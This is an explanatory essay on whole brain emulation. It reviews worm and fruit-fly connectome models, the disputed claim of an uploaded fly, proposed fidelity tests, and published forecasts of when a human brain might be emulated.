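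Forecasts also need to be compared with a simple baseline. The recordings track calcium, which rises when a neuron fires and falls slowly afterwards, so each frame usually looks much like the last. If successive frames have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls by the same proportion with each step, a program that just repeats the current frame scores 0.9 one step ahead and 0.04 thirty steps ahead. A high score on short forecasts may therefore be little evidence that a model copies the brain well.

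### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

The biologist John White and his colleagues published a nearly complete map of the nervous system of the worm C. elegans in 1986. The worm has only about 300 neurons, but there is still no accepted emulation of it. A researcher who is making a new attempt published a history of the earlier ones in Asterisk in 2025.

In 2004, a group at Hiroshima University released a simulated worm that responded to a poke on the head. The group knew which neurons were connected but not their electrical properties, so it used machine learning to find values that made the model respond like a real worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, aimed to build a complete model but stalled for lack of data. Around the same time, David Dalrymple at MIT planned to use light to disturb the neurons of living worms thousands of times and record what followed.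 He wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012.

According to Asterisk, the instruments were to blame. For decades, the only way to measure what the wiring diagram leaves out, such as synapse strength, was to attach electrodes to individual cells, about three at a time. White's map also combined parts of five worms, so even a perfect model of it would not have been an emulation of any one of them.

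Different settings can produce the same output, so fitting the missing values to behaviour, as the Hiroshima group did, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a motor neuron receives signals from two sensory neurons, A and B, which always fire together at 10 spikes a second when something touches the worm. In one model the motor neuron's rate is 0.9 times A's plus 0.1 times B's, and in another it is half of A's plus half of B's, so both models give 10 spikes a second. If A is silenced, the first model's rate falls to 1 and the second's to 5. Silencing A in a living worm would show which model, if either, is right.

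This is a perturbation test, the closest laboratory equivalent to the formal requirement that an emulation follow the same internal rule as the original. It can only rule out errors that the chosen disturbances reveal. Even the worm has 45,451 pairs of neurons that could be silenced, and the result may depend on whether the worm is hungry. The animal also has to survive the experiment, and researchers can't return it to the same state for each test as they can with a model.

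Perturbation data already show that the wiring diagram does not fully explain neural activity. When experimenters measured how activity spreads through a living worm, it did not closely follow the anatomy. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to chemical signals that neurons release outside synapses.

The standard proposed in Asterisk is stricter than any the worm models have met. A good simulation should do what the nervous system does and predict a real nervous system's future activity from the same starting conditions. It should respond to a poke or a light as the real worm would, and it should keep behaving like a worm instead of accumulating error.

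The last condition may be impossible to meet if read literally, since two real worms that started in the same state would probably drift apart too. It works better as a comparison of typical behavior. Suppose real worms reverse direction about once a minute under some set of conditions. A model doesn't need to reverse at the same moments as a particular worm, but if it reverses once a minute at first and once every five minutes after a simulated day in the same conditions, its error is growing.

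According to the essay, newer tools make the task possible. Fast microscopes can now film calcium signals throughout a worm's brain, and software could use data from thousands of worms to work out the missing values. The essay also concedes that signals outside synapses and the shapes of individual neurons might cause trouble. People were confident in 2011 too, so the forecast deserves some caution, though the data are much better now.

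### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The model that Shiu and colleagues built from the fruit fly's connectome has 127,400 neurons and almost nothing to adjust. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

*τ*ₘ d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*, *τ*ₛ d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *v*₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input it has recently received. The voltage drifts back towards rest over about 20 milliseconds (*τ*ₘ), and the input fades over about 5 milliseconds (*τ*ₛ). When *v* passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and starts again from rest. Each spike changes *g* in the receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells, upwards if the sending cell is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. The 0.275 is the only number the team chose freely. Solving the equations shows that one active synapse lifts the voltage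 by at most 0.043 millivolts, so about 160 must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

The team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run, but in only one run out of 100 when the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths. The model also made untested predictions. One was that activating a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e, which researchers had linked to a liking for low salt, would discourage feeding. When the team activated those neurons in living flies with light, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar. They still responded to very strong sugar, as predicted.

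Of the 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% agreed with the experiments, but many of them were easy. In one screen, the team activated 106 types of neuron in living flies and recorded whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types and was right about ten. It predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of those did cause some. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types caused movement, so a program that always predicted no movement would have scored 87%. Without this screen, the model's success rate is 84%, which is more informative.

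The failures show what the model is missing. Its neurons are silent until something drives them, so activating an inhibitory cell has no effect when the cells it inhibits are already silent. One cell type the model got wrong, Phantom, probably works by silencing another inhibitory cell. A second, Usnea, seems to depend on a neuropeptide, a type of signalling molecule that the model leaves out.

These results are good evidence that wiring determines a lot in the fly, at least in circuits for feeding and grooming. Most of the tests were perturbations, which makes them more convincing than a match to passive recordings. But most only tested whether a cell responds or matters at all, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's exact firing rates to be accurate. Asterisk doesn't even call the model a simulation, because it can't reproduce what a whole fly brain does.

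### The claim of an uploaded fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the announcement and a plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, called the result "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

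Eon Systems' follow-up, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains how the fly works. Its brain is mainly the model by Shiu, who works for the company, and its body is a published physical model with 87 joints. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the software then reads a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. One pair controls steering, for instance, and another neuron controls forward speed. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. The fly cannot learn, and the visual activity shown in the video has little influence on its behavior.

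Eon Systems claims much less in its explanation than in the announcement. It describes its fly model as a research and demonstration platform, not as proof that structure alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

Neuroscientists objected mainly to what the video seemed to show. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that a body that can already walk and groom can hide the faults of the brain attached to it. Such a body could smooth even random signals into what looks like fly behaviour. The surroundings were also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether the model had the activity that neuroscientists would look for in a real fly, such as the patch of active neurons that acts as a compass by moving around a ring as the fly turns.

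Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made the same point with an experiment, described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The team connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained a network between them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for getting closer to a goal. The fly walked, but a worm has no legs, so its wiring can't have contained instructions for walking.

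The Transmitter also reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the model's parts, but the company says it set the connections by hand. The criticism holds either way, because something other than the connectome produces the fly's steps. Shiu told the magazine that the fly was not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Other virtual flies show that realistic movement proves little. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies convincingly under the control of a network trained on the movements of real flies, with no copied brain. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, trained a controller with the layout of the fly's connectome and found that it learned from less experience than controllers with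 other layouts. This suggests that the wiring is useful for controlling a body, but not that it could do so without training. By September 2026, hobbyists were posting videos of fly connectomes playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations he could check had no full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration had overlearned a single track and hardly used its visual input.

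### Swapping the brain and keeping the body

A fair test of behaviour changes only the brain and keeps the body and its connections to the brain fixed. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran this test on a model of 172,433 neurons that covers the fly's brain and its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. They kept Shiu's values for the neurons and did not train the model. The virtual fly had to find odour sources in nine walled arenas.

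| What controlled the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| The connectome | 95% |
| A rewired version, with the same number and signs of connections for each neuron | 18% |
| The connectome without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 11% |
| A random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| The connectome's own leg commands, replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The rewired fly, a control that the Eon video lacked, had the same body, senses and number of synapses, so the difference must come from which neurons connect to which.

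But the connectome contributed less than the table suggests, because it determined only that the fly should approach the odour. The team wrote the rule for steering, which compares the odour on the fly's left and right and calculates which way to turn. The brain model supplies a single number that scales the turn, based on the balance between output neurons that favour approach and those that favour avoidance. When the team fixed this number by hand at about its normal value, in a smaller arena, the fly without a mushroom body reached every source in every run, and the rewired fly reached 85% of them.

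Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose function in living flies is known, such as the one from sugar to the proboscis. They wrote down the success criteria before running the tests, and seven pathways passed. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least about 2% of the synapses onto their targets. One of the failed pathways runs from the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers escape, to a muscle used for jumping. In real flies the two cells are joined partly by direct electrical connections, which the connectome doesn't record. When the team added a substitute for these connections by hand, the pathway worked.

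Even the tests that the model passed need careful interpretation. Two of them concern neurons that steer the fly, and the criterion was that activating one should increase the drive to the legs on the same side. Both neurons met it. In the simulated body, however, more drive on one side turns the fly away from that side, whereas a living fly turns towards it. Writing the criterion in advance stopped the team from changing it to fit the results, but couldn't guarantee that it was the right criterion.

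When the team removed 5% of the neurons at random, the fly still reached an average of 2.5 of the three sources. When the team removed the 1% with the most synapses, the legs almost stopped and the fly reached none. A fly model could therefore have more than 95% of its neurons, enough to count as a whole brain by the usual structural definition, and still be unable to walk.

### Learning over time

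A model with fixed synapses can pass every test so far, so testers also have to check whether it learns. Minnick and colleagues added a learning rule to one set of synapses in the mushroom body. When a simulated fly smelled an odour and received a punishment signal, the rule weakened the synapses from active odour cells onto neurons that favour approach. All 20 simulated flies went to the odour before training, and none did afterwards.

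The model had not learned that the odour predicted punishment, although it behaved like a fly that had. Simulated flies that received the punishment signal without the odour also avoided the odour afterwards. About two thirds of the model's odour cells fired all the time, so punishment weakened their synapses even when there was no odour. In a living fly, only 5 to 10% of these cells respond to an odour.

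The team then reduced the strength of one class of synapse in the smell pathway to 15% of its original value. Far fewer odour cells fired without an odour, and the learning became specific. All 20 flies that received punishment alone still went to the odour, and all 20 that received odour and punishment together avoided it. The mechanism can work, but only after an adjustment that did not come from the connectome. The uncorrected model would have passed if the team had not run the punishment-only control.

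An experiment of this length can't reveal slow errors. If a learning rule strengthened certain synapses by an extra 1% each day and nothing corrected it, after a year they would be about 38 times as strong as they should be. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings in every species are still at least a hundred times shorter than the animal's life, so there is little data to compare a long run with. Long tests are easier with small animals such as fruit flies, which live for weeks. A tester could run a model fly through an entire life and check whether it came to behave like an old fly.

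### Reference models and artificial brains

Some questions are easier to answer without an animal. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest two ways of doing this in their 2008 roadmap, where they complain that neuroscientists mostly find errors by repeating experiments or when something unexpected happens.

The first method uses a "gold standard" model, built with as much detail as possible. Researchers simplify it step by step and note when its behaviour changes. If a small circuit works the same way with 1,000 compartments per neuron as with 50, but differently with five, then 50 may be enough for that circuit. Researchers can measure everything in both versions, so they can compare them far more precisely than they could with living tissue. However, the reference model may itself be wrong. If it leaves out neuropeptides, simplifying it won't show that they matter.

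The second method starts with artificial data for which the right answer is known. A program called NETMORPH grows simulated neurons with realistic branches and connects them. Another program can cut this simulated tissue into virtual slices, which researchers then run through the software they use for real brains. If the tissue has 10,000 synapses and the software reports 9,800, of which 9,700 are real, it has missed 300 and reported 100 that don't exist. Researchers couldn't measure these errors so exactly in a real brain, because they don't know its true number of synapses. They could test models of activity in the same way, by recording from a simulated brain, fitting a model to the recording, and checking whether the fit recovers the connection strengths they had set. Real tissue has tears, stains and other faults that a virtual slice may lack, so accuracy on artificial data is probably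 an upper limit on accuracy with real tissue.

### Functional tests for human emulations

For human brains, Linssen and Koene propose a large battery of tests at two levels. At the network level, testers would measure how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, which cells fire together and how the network responds to stimuli. These measures can catch technical faults. For example, simulation time steps that are too long make neurons fire in unison for no biological reason.

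At the level of the person, testers would use many of the tasks psychologists already use. An emulation might find its way through a maze, rotate a shape in its mind or keep a running total while hearing new numbers. In the Stroop test, it would see the word "red" in green ink and have to name the ink's color. Other tests would cover planning, language, social understanding, professional skill and memories that only the original person has. A conversation would touch on some of these, but the tests would score each one separately.

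A faithful emulation reproduces the original's faults, so a higher test score can mean a worse match. Suppose a bookkeeper scores 1.5 units above average in arithmetic and 1 below average in remembering faces. Emulation A scores 1.5 above average in arithmetic and 1 above in faces, while emulation B scores 1.2 above and 0.8 below. A has the higher total score, but it differs from the bookkeeper by 1 unit on average, and B differs by only 0.25. If the bookkeeper's own scores change by about 0.3 when she repeats the tests, B's scores are as close to hers as her own repeat scores are. These repeat scores serve the same purpose as the noise ceiling for recordings.

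Linssen and Koene want the test battery mainly to guide decisions about how to use limited resources. Adding mechanisms makes a model much slower to fit, because the mechanisms interact. Higher numerical precision requires more storage. One value for each of 100 trillion synapses takes up 800 terabytes at the usual 64 bits and 100 terabytes at 8 bits. Engineers could run the same emulation at both precisions and keep the 8-bit version if the scores stayed the same. In principle, they would look for the highest fidelity their resources allow.

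Testing a model against the brain it copies requires a single measure of fidelity, which Linssen and Koene accept is hard to define. Someone has to decide whether a lost memory counts for more than slower arithmetic, and a musician and an accountant may well disagree. Linssen and Koene expect companies to offer emulations of different quality at different prices, which risks leaving poorer people with impaired minds. They therefore recommend legal standards with a minimum set of tests.

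They regard even a comprehensive battery of tests as necessary but not sufficient. Being uploaded could itself change someone's personality or goals, so a difference in scores might come from the experience rather than a bad copy. They therefore suggest running the first tests immediately after the upload. A language model could also learn to give the right answers, as it could in conversation, so the psychological scores mean little without the network tests.

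### The animal counterpart of intellectual work

For an animal, the nearest equivalent to a substantial share of intellectual work is a substantial share of what that animal could do and learn. A fruit fly looks for food, grooms, flies, escapes, courts, sleeps and learns which smells to avoid. We could list and weight these activities, as we could a bookkeeper's tasks.

Weighting the entries by time would be a mistake for flies. They spend much of the day asleep or sitting still, so a model that did nothing would score well. Escaping from a predator would barely count because it takes a fraction of a second, yet a fly needs it to survive. A better list might give equal weight to each major behaviour and require the model to choose between them, for example when a hungry fly meets both food and a threat. Reproducing half the behaviours on the list would be a reasonable, though arbitrary, minimum.

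By that measure, no fly model is close. Minnick and colleagues' model approaches odours and avoids walls with the help of rules its designers wrote, and after an adjustment it can learn to avoid an odour. Shiu's model predicts which neurons take part in feeding and grooming but has no body. Eon's fly can walk, groom and feed in sequence, though most of the skill comes from the body. None of these models courts, sleeps or flies.

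The list should also include tasks the builders didn't know about in advance, since they could add a rule for a task they expected. For a mouse, whose behaviour depends more on learning, most of the weight could go to new problems, such as a signal whose meaning changes halfway through the experiment.

Such a list tests whether a model can do what flies or mice do, but a model of an average fly could pass. To find out whether a scan has preserved anything specific to one animal, researchers could train ten pairs of flies, teaching one fly in each pair to avoid one odour and its partner to avoid another. They would scan all 20 and give the scans to modellers who didn't know which fly had learned what. If each model avoided one of the two odours, the modellers could use that to judge which fly in each pair had received which training. Guessing would get all ten pairs right about once in a thousand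 attempts. A model built only from synapse counts might well fail, because learning can weaken a synapse without removing it.

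## How the chosen threshold changes a forecast

No model has yet passed a blind test of this kind, even for a fly, and nobody has scanned a whole human brain. Published dates for the first human emulation run from the late 2040s to 2125. Forecasters disagree about how fast the technology will improve, and they also count different events as the first emulation. One may mean a network that sleeps and wakes, another a mind that can do useful work, and another a copy of a particular person.

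### One name for three events

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster estimates a 50% chance that by 2060 someone will run a model of a human brain that shows brain-like activity. If that happens, she estimates a 40% chance that such a model will also do useful intellectual work by then. If one does, she estimates a 50% chance that it will also be a faithful copy of the person whose brain it models.

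| Event by 2060 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-like activity | 0.5 | 50% |
| Useful intellectual work | 0.5 × 0.4 | 20% |
| A faithful individual | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 10% |

A journalist could report any of these figures as the forecaster's prediction for whole brain emulation, and someone who read two articles with different figures might think she had changed her mind.

Matching forecasts can also mislead. Suppose a second forecaster accepts her 40% and her 50%, and also says "20%", but means the probability of a faithful individual. His probability for brain-like activity must then be 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.5), or 100%, while hers is 50%.

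The choice of threshold also affects how we judge old predictions. In 2009, Scientific American reported Henry Markram's promise of a simulated human brain within ten years. If matching the brain's number of neurons is enough, Fudan University's simulation fulfilled that promise in 2023, about four years late. By Bostrom's threshold, nobody has fulfilled it yet.

### What each forecast refers to

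Some forecasts concern resources. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that human emulations should be possible before mid-century if models at the level of electrophysiology are detailed enough, and emulations of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. They based these dates on the price of computing, so they were estimating when a project could afford to run an emulation if it already had the scan and the neuron models. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 projects that the price of wiring diagrams will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price a human connectome would cost $86 billion, but it would be only a wiring diagram, not an emulation.

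Bostrom repeated the mid-century estimate in *Superintelligence* and warned that it was very uncertain. By then he was defining success as the ability to do intellectual work, which the 2008 calculation had not covered. He said only that the prerequisites might be available by mid-century, but a reader could easily take this as a date for a working mind.

He was more confident that emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years, because it depended on several difficult technologies that nobody had developed. That period ends in 2029. With less than three years left, nobody has mapped even a mouse's whole brain, so he is almost certain to be right. If his threshold had been lower, and any human-scale simulation with brain-like activity had counted as success, Fudan's run would arguably have proved him wrong after nine years.

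Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, gives his own dates in an essay for Asimov Press. He expects an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s at a cost of about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many individuals.

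*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, argues that most quantitative forecasts, including those in the 2025 report, assume a brain with frozen synapses. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not for longer. Schons may have more in mind, since he lists plasticity among the things any viable emulation must include, but the report's minimal brain emulation does not require it. A reader therefore can't tell from the date alone whether the emulated bookkeeper would remember Monday's invoices on Tuesday.

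Other forecasters require an emulation to reproduce a particular person. In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) define emulation as a model of an entire human brain with its thoughts, feelings, memories and skills intact. They describe four scenarios for what might happen by 2063, the most likely of which includes emulation. That ranking alone doesn't show that emulation is more likely than not, since the most likely of four scenarios could have only a 30% chance.

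*What are memories made of?*, the survey of 312 neuroscientists, used an equally strict definition. An emulation had to copy the original brain's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell its responses from the original's. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of achieving this for the roundworm *C. elegans* by about 2045, for a mouse by 2065 and for a human by 2125. For a human, the median estimates were a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200.

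Online forecasts show the effect of wording more directly. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, the market *Full digitization (not necessarily emulation) of a human brain by 2035* requires only a scan that captures the wiring, approximate synapse strengths and cell types. Its price implied a 34% chance. Another market, *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed*, requires a running copy that preserves memory and personality. Its price implied a 10% chance, even though its deadline is 2040, five years later. Both markets are small, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

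In October 2025, the estimate from 173 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus for *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) was November 2073. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) uses a computer model of the question and gives a median of 2064.

| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human emulation is affordable, if electrophysiology is enough | Before mid-century |
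| Bostrom, 2014 | A model does a substantial share of the original's intellectual work | Not before about 2029 |
| Sandberg, 2014 | A one-to-one model of the whole brain's function runs in real time | Median 2064, if it ever happens |
| Eth and colleagues, 2014 | A human mind runs with memories and skills intact | By 2063 in the likeliest of four scenarios |
| *What are memories made of?*, 2025 | A model responds indistinguishably from its own original | Median 2125 |
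| Schons in Asimov Press, 2026 | A convincing but generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | A human brain "successfully emulated in full" | November 2073 |
| Manifold | Uploading preserves memory and personality | 10% before 2040 |
| Manifold | Someone digitises a human brain without having to run it | 34% by 2035 |

Definitions explain only part of the spread in forecasts. Schons expects a good model of a fly, with some 140,000 neurons, by about 2034, while the surveyed neuroscientists gave only even odds of emulating a worm, with about 300, by 2045. The survey's strict wording probably accounts for some of this gap, but many respondents must also expect slower progress than he does. The survey's median date for emulating a human brain is very rough, because only about 8% of the researchers who received the survey answered it, and they had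 to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150.

### How the required detail moves the date

The 2008 roadmap makes it possible to see how much a stricter threshold could cost in years. For most of their eleven levels of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of parts in the brain by the calculations each part needs per step and the number of steps per second. At level 5, electrophysiology, the parts are short stretches of neuron with their own voltages and ion channels:

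10¹⁵ parts × 10³ calculations × 10⁴ steps = 10²² calculations per second

They then estimated when $1 million would buy a computer this fast. On the slower of their two trends, based on ordinary computers, a dollar buys ten times as much computing every 6.4 years. On the faster trend, based on the price of supercomputers, the same increase takes 3.7 years. On the slower trend, a project with $1 billion could start about 19 years earlier than one with $1 million.

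| Level of detail | Calculations per second | $1 million, faster trend | $1 million, slower trend | $1 billion, slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Averaged activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 | 2004 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 | 2023 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 | 2049 |
| 6. Chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 | 2068 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 | 2081 |
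| 10. Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 | 2182 |

Moving from spiking neurons to electrophysiology takes 10,000 times as much computing, which adds 14 years on the faster trend and 26 on the slower one. (The roadmap's own figures for level 4 actually multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the listed demand, which would delay that level by another four to six years.)

Nobody knows which level of detail each kind of success needs. Suppose simulating spiking neurons is enough to reproduce sleep waves, but reproducing one person's memories also requires simulating chemical concentrations inside the cells. On the slower trend, a billion-dollar project could afford a computer for the first task in 2023 and for the second in 2068. Two forecasters who agreed about computing could therefore give dates 45 years apart.

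The slower trend has been more accurate so far. Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee that cost about $600 million, passed 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2022. On that budget, the slower trend would reach this speed in 2024 and the faster one in 2009. If the slower trend continues, emulation at level 5 before mid-century would require about $1 billion for computing alone.

All these dates are for an emulation that runs at human speed. One that ran a thousand times slower would need a thousandth of the computing power, and a project could afford it 19 years earlier on the slower trend. A forecast therefore also depends on whether an emulation that takes hours to answer counts as a success.

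### How Sandberg's model produces a date

A fast enough computer is useless without a scan and good neuron models. Sandberg combined all three in a Monte Carlo model, which draws random values for the uncertain quantities, works out the result, and repeats this many times. He generated 100,000 possible futures. In each, emulation arrives in the year

*T* = max(*H*, *S* + *a*, *S* + *b*)

Here *H* is the year when a project can afford enough computing, *S* is the year when serious work on scanning whole brains begins, *a* is the number of years scanning then takes, and *b* is the number of years neuroscientists take to turn a scan into a working model. The function "max" gives the latest of the three dates, because an emulation isn't possible before then.

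Sandberg let *S* fall anywhere in the 30 years after 2014. He centred *a* on ten years, roughly the length of the Human Genome Project, with a standard deviation of ten. He gave *b* a standard deviation of 30 years because he considered neuroscience the hardest part to predict. *H* depends on a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a projection of computing prices, and *R*, the level of detail the emulation needs.

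The input *R* represents the success level. Sandberg defined it as the resolution at which scale separation occurs, so that a coarser model would lack relevant functions and a finer one would gain nothing. Following the 2007 workshop, he centred his estimate near electrophysiology, with a spread of one level. But which functions are relevant depends on what the emulation is for. Someone forecasting when an emulation will reproduce sleep waves could reasonably choose a lower *R* than someone forecasting when one will preserve a person's memories.

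In one invented future, a billion-dollar project needs level 5 and, on the roadmap's slower trend, can afford the computer in 2049. Serious research begins in 2030. Scanning takes 12 years and is ready in 2042, while neuroscience takes 30 and is ready in 2060. Emulation arrives in 2060, when the last of the three is ready. If spiking neurons are enough, the project can afford the computer in 2023, but emulation still arrives in 2060. If the emulation needs level 6, the project can't afford the computer until 2068, which delays emulation until then.

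In Sandberg's model, a lower threshold brings the date forward only when computing would otherwise have been the last requirement met. The model probably understates the threshold's effect, because *R* doesn't affect how long scanning and neuroscience take. In practice, an emulation that only has to sleep and wake needs fewer measurements of each cell than one that has to keep learning for years. A forecaster could correct this by choosing *a* and *b* separately for each kind of success.

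The results depend heavily on how computing prices change. Sandberg fitted two historical data sets with curves that eventually level off, and also tried steady exponential growth.

| Computing trend | Median | Middle half of the dates | Futures in which computing is never sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| Older data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
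| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

The medians cover only the futures in which emulation arrives. With the main data, emulation arrives in 80% of futures, and in half of those it arrives by 2064, so the overall chance by then is 40%. With the older data, the median is 2059, but the overall chance by that year is only about 25%. Quoting "50% by 2064" without the condition "if it ever arrives" therefore overstates the forecast. Even the 40% figure depends on emulation being possible in principle, since Sandberg did not try to estimate the chance that the brain can't be computed or that no scan could capture what matters.

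Sandberg warns that his model's predictions mostly combine his own guesses, but the model is useful because anyone can see those guesses and change them. His guess about scanning may already need changing, because costs have changed quickly. Schons writes in Asimov Press that a 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, with $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading alone. Schons now thinks one could be completed in about five years for $100 million, using software that checks traced neurons and a method of swelling tissue so that ordinary microscopes can image it.

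### Would there be any warning?

If emulation were approaching, one might expect simulations to improve visibly along the way. Bostrom argues that this depends on which technology matures last.

If scanning or computing were the last technology to mature, researchers would already have good neuron models and could show that the models worked in small brains. As microscopes and computers improved, they would emulate a worm, then a honeybee, a mouse, a monkey and finally a person, and each success would make the next easier to foresee.

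If the neuron models come last, there may be no such sequence, only Bostrom's simulated brain stuck in something like a seizure. Suppose these models contain ten serious errors, any one of which is enough to cause the seizure. After nine repairs the seizure would continue, and the tenth could produce a coherent, waking mind. Until then, nobody could tell from the output whether nine errors remained or one, and even the modellers might not know how many there were.

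If Bostrom is right, simulations below the threshold are of little use for predicting how soon an emulation will succeed. A network that produces nothing useful may be one correction away from thought, while one that produces convincing sleep waves may be decades away, since randomly connected neurons can produce such rhythms too.

In Sandberg's main results, neuroscience came last in 35% of futures, computing in 56% and scanning in 8%. With the older computing data, neuroscience came last in 51%. He makes the same point as Bostrom about futures where neuroscience comes last, and adds that a breakthrough could come after society had stopped paying attention to a field that seemed stuck. Computers would have kept getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first emulation might soon have many copies.

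There are good reasons to expect more gradual progress. A wrong equation for a type of synapse would probably cause trouble in a mouse as well as in a person, and it would be much cheaper to find in a mouse. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse brain has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human brain, so a project could afford the computing for a mouse 11 to 19 years earlier. Destructive scanning is another reason to start with animals, because modellers who found that they had failed to record an important molecule could not scan the same person's brain again.

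Existing models also tend to fail only partially. The fly models predict some responses well and others badly, and researchers have traced several of the failures to particular missing signals. If models of larger brains fail in the same way, abilities will appear one at a time. The seizure Bostrom describes is most plausible when every part depends on every other part, which may be true of the balance of excitation and inhibition across the cortex.

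*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning one human brain in a year using expanded tissue would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Outsiders would notice a project of that size, even if they could not tell whether the emulation was about to work.

Emulating animals cannot give warning of every human ability. Mice don't talk, so a team could emulate them perfectly and still not know whether its human model would produce a sentence. A sequence of animal emulations also guarantees a long warning only if each step takes a long time. On Schons's dates, the public would have ten years or more between the mouse and human emulations, but a team with an automated scanning line and spare computing capacity might need only months.

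According to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, the main barrier at present is a lack of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Bostrom's abrupt case is therefore more relevant than it would be if computing speed were the main barrier. But much of the missing data has to come from slow, visible laboratory work, so a complete surprise seems unlikely for now.

### Whether AI arrives first

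AI systems that don't copy a brain already do a great deal of intellectual work, while nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. A forecast of when machines will do a person's intellectual work is therefore no longer even a rough forecast of when emulation will succeed, though both could once have been taken as predictions of human-level machine intelligence.

In Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, emulation counts as first only if someone creates a "viable (functioning, lasting, sane, etc.)" emulated human, based on a direct simulation of the connectome, before any other digital system can equal or surpass most or all core human cognitive capabilities. If neither happens before 2060, neither counts as first. In October 2025, the forecast on an earlier copy of the question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), was a 1% chance for emulation, based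 on 434 forecasters.

The words "lasting" and "sane" rule out a frozen model that made sense for only two minutes. A looser definition would probably not change the result much, given how far AI has already come. The 1% is also a poor guide to whether emulation will ever happen, since someone certain that it will arrive in 2073 could still give it no chance of coming first.

The 2026 memo also concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will come before human emulation. Its author thinks human emulation is decades away unless AGI speeds it up, expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, and sees essentially no overlap between the two sets of dates. The claim of essentially no overlap is a little too strong, since Schons's date for human emulation has wide error bars and the memo's author concedes that funding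 on the scale of today's AI spending would bring emulation closer. The weaker claim that AGI will probably come first is well supported.

AGI would not produce an emulation overnight. Advanced AI could trace neurons and design experiments very quickly, but it would still have to wait for cells and chemicals. The memo contains rough times for three steps that mostly have to follow one another:

| Step after AGI | Time |
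|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change, using cells that take 1 to 3 months to mature | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan and emulate at least one mouse, and check its behaviour | 2 to 4 months |
| Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

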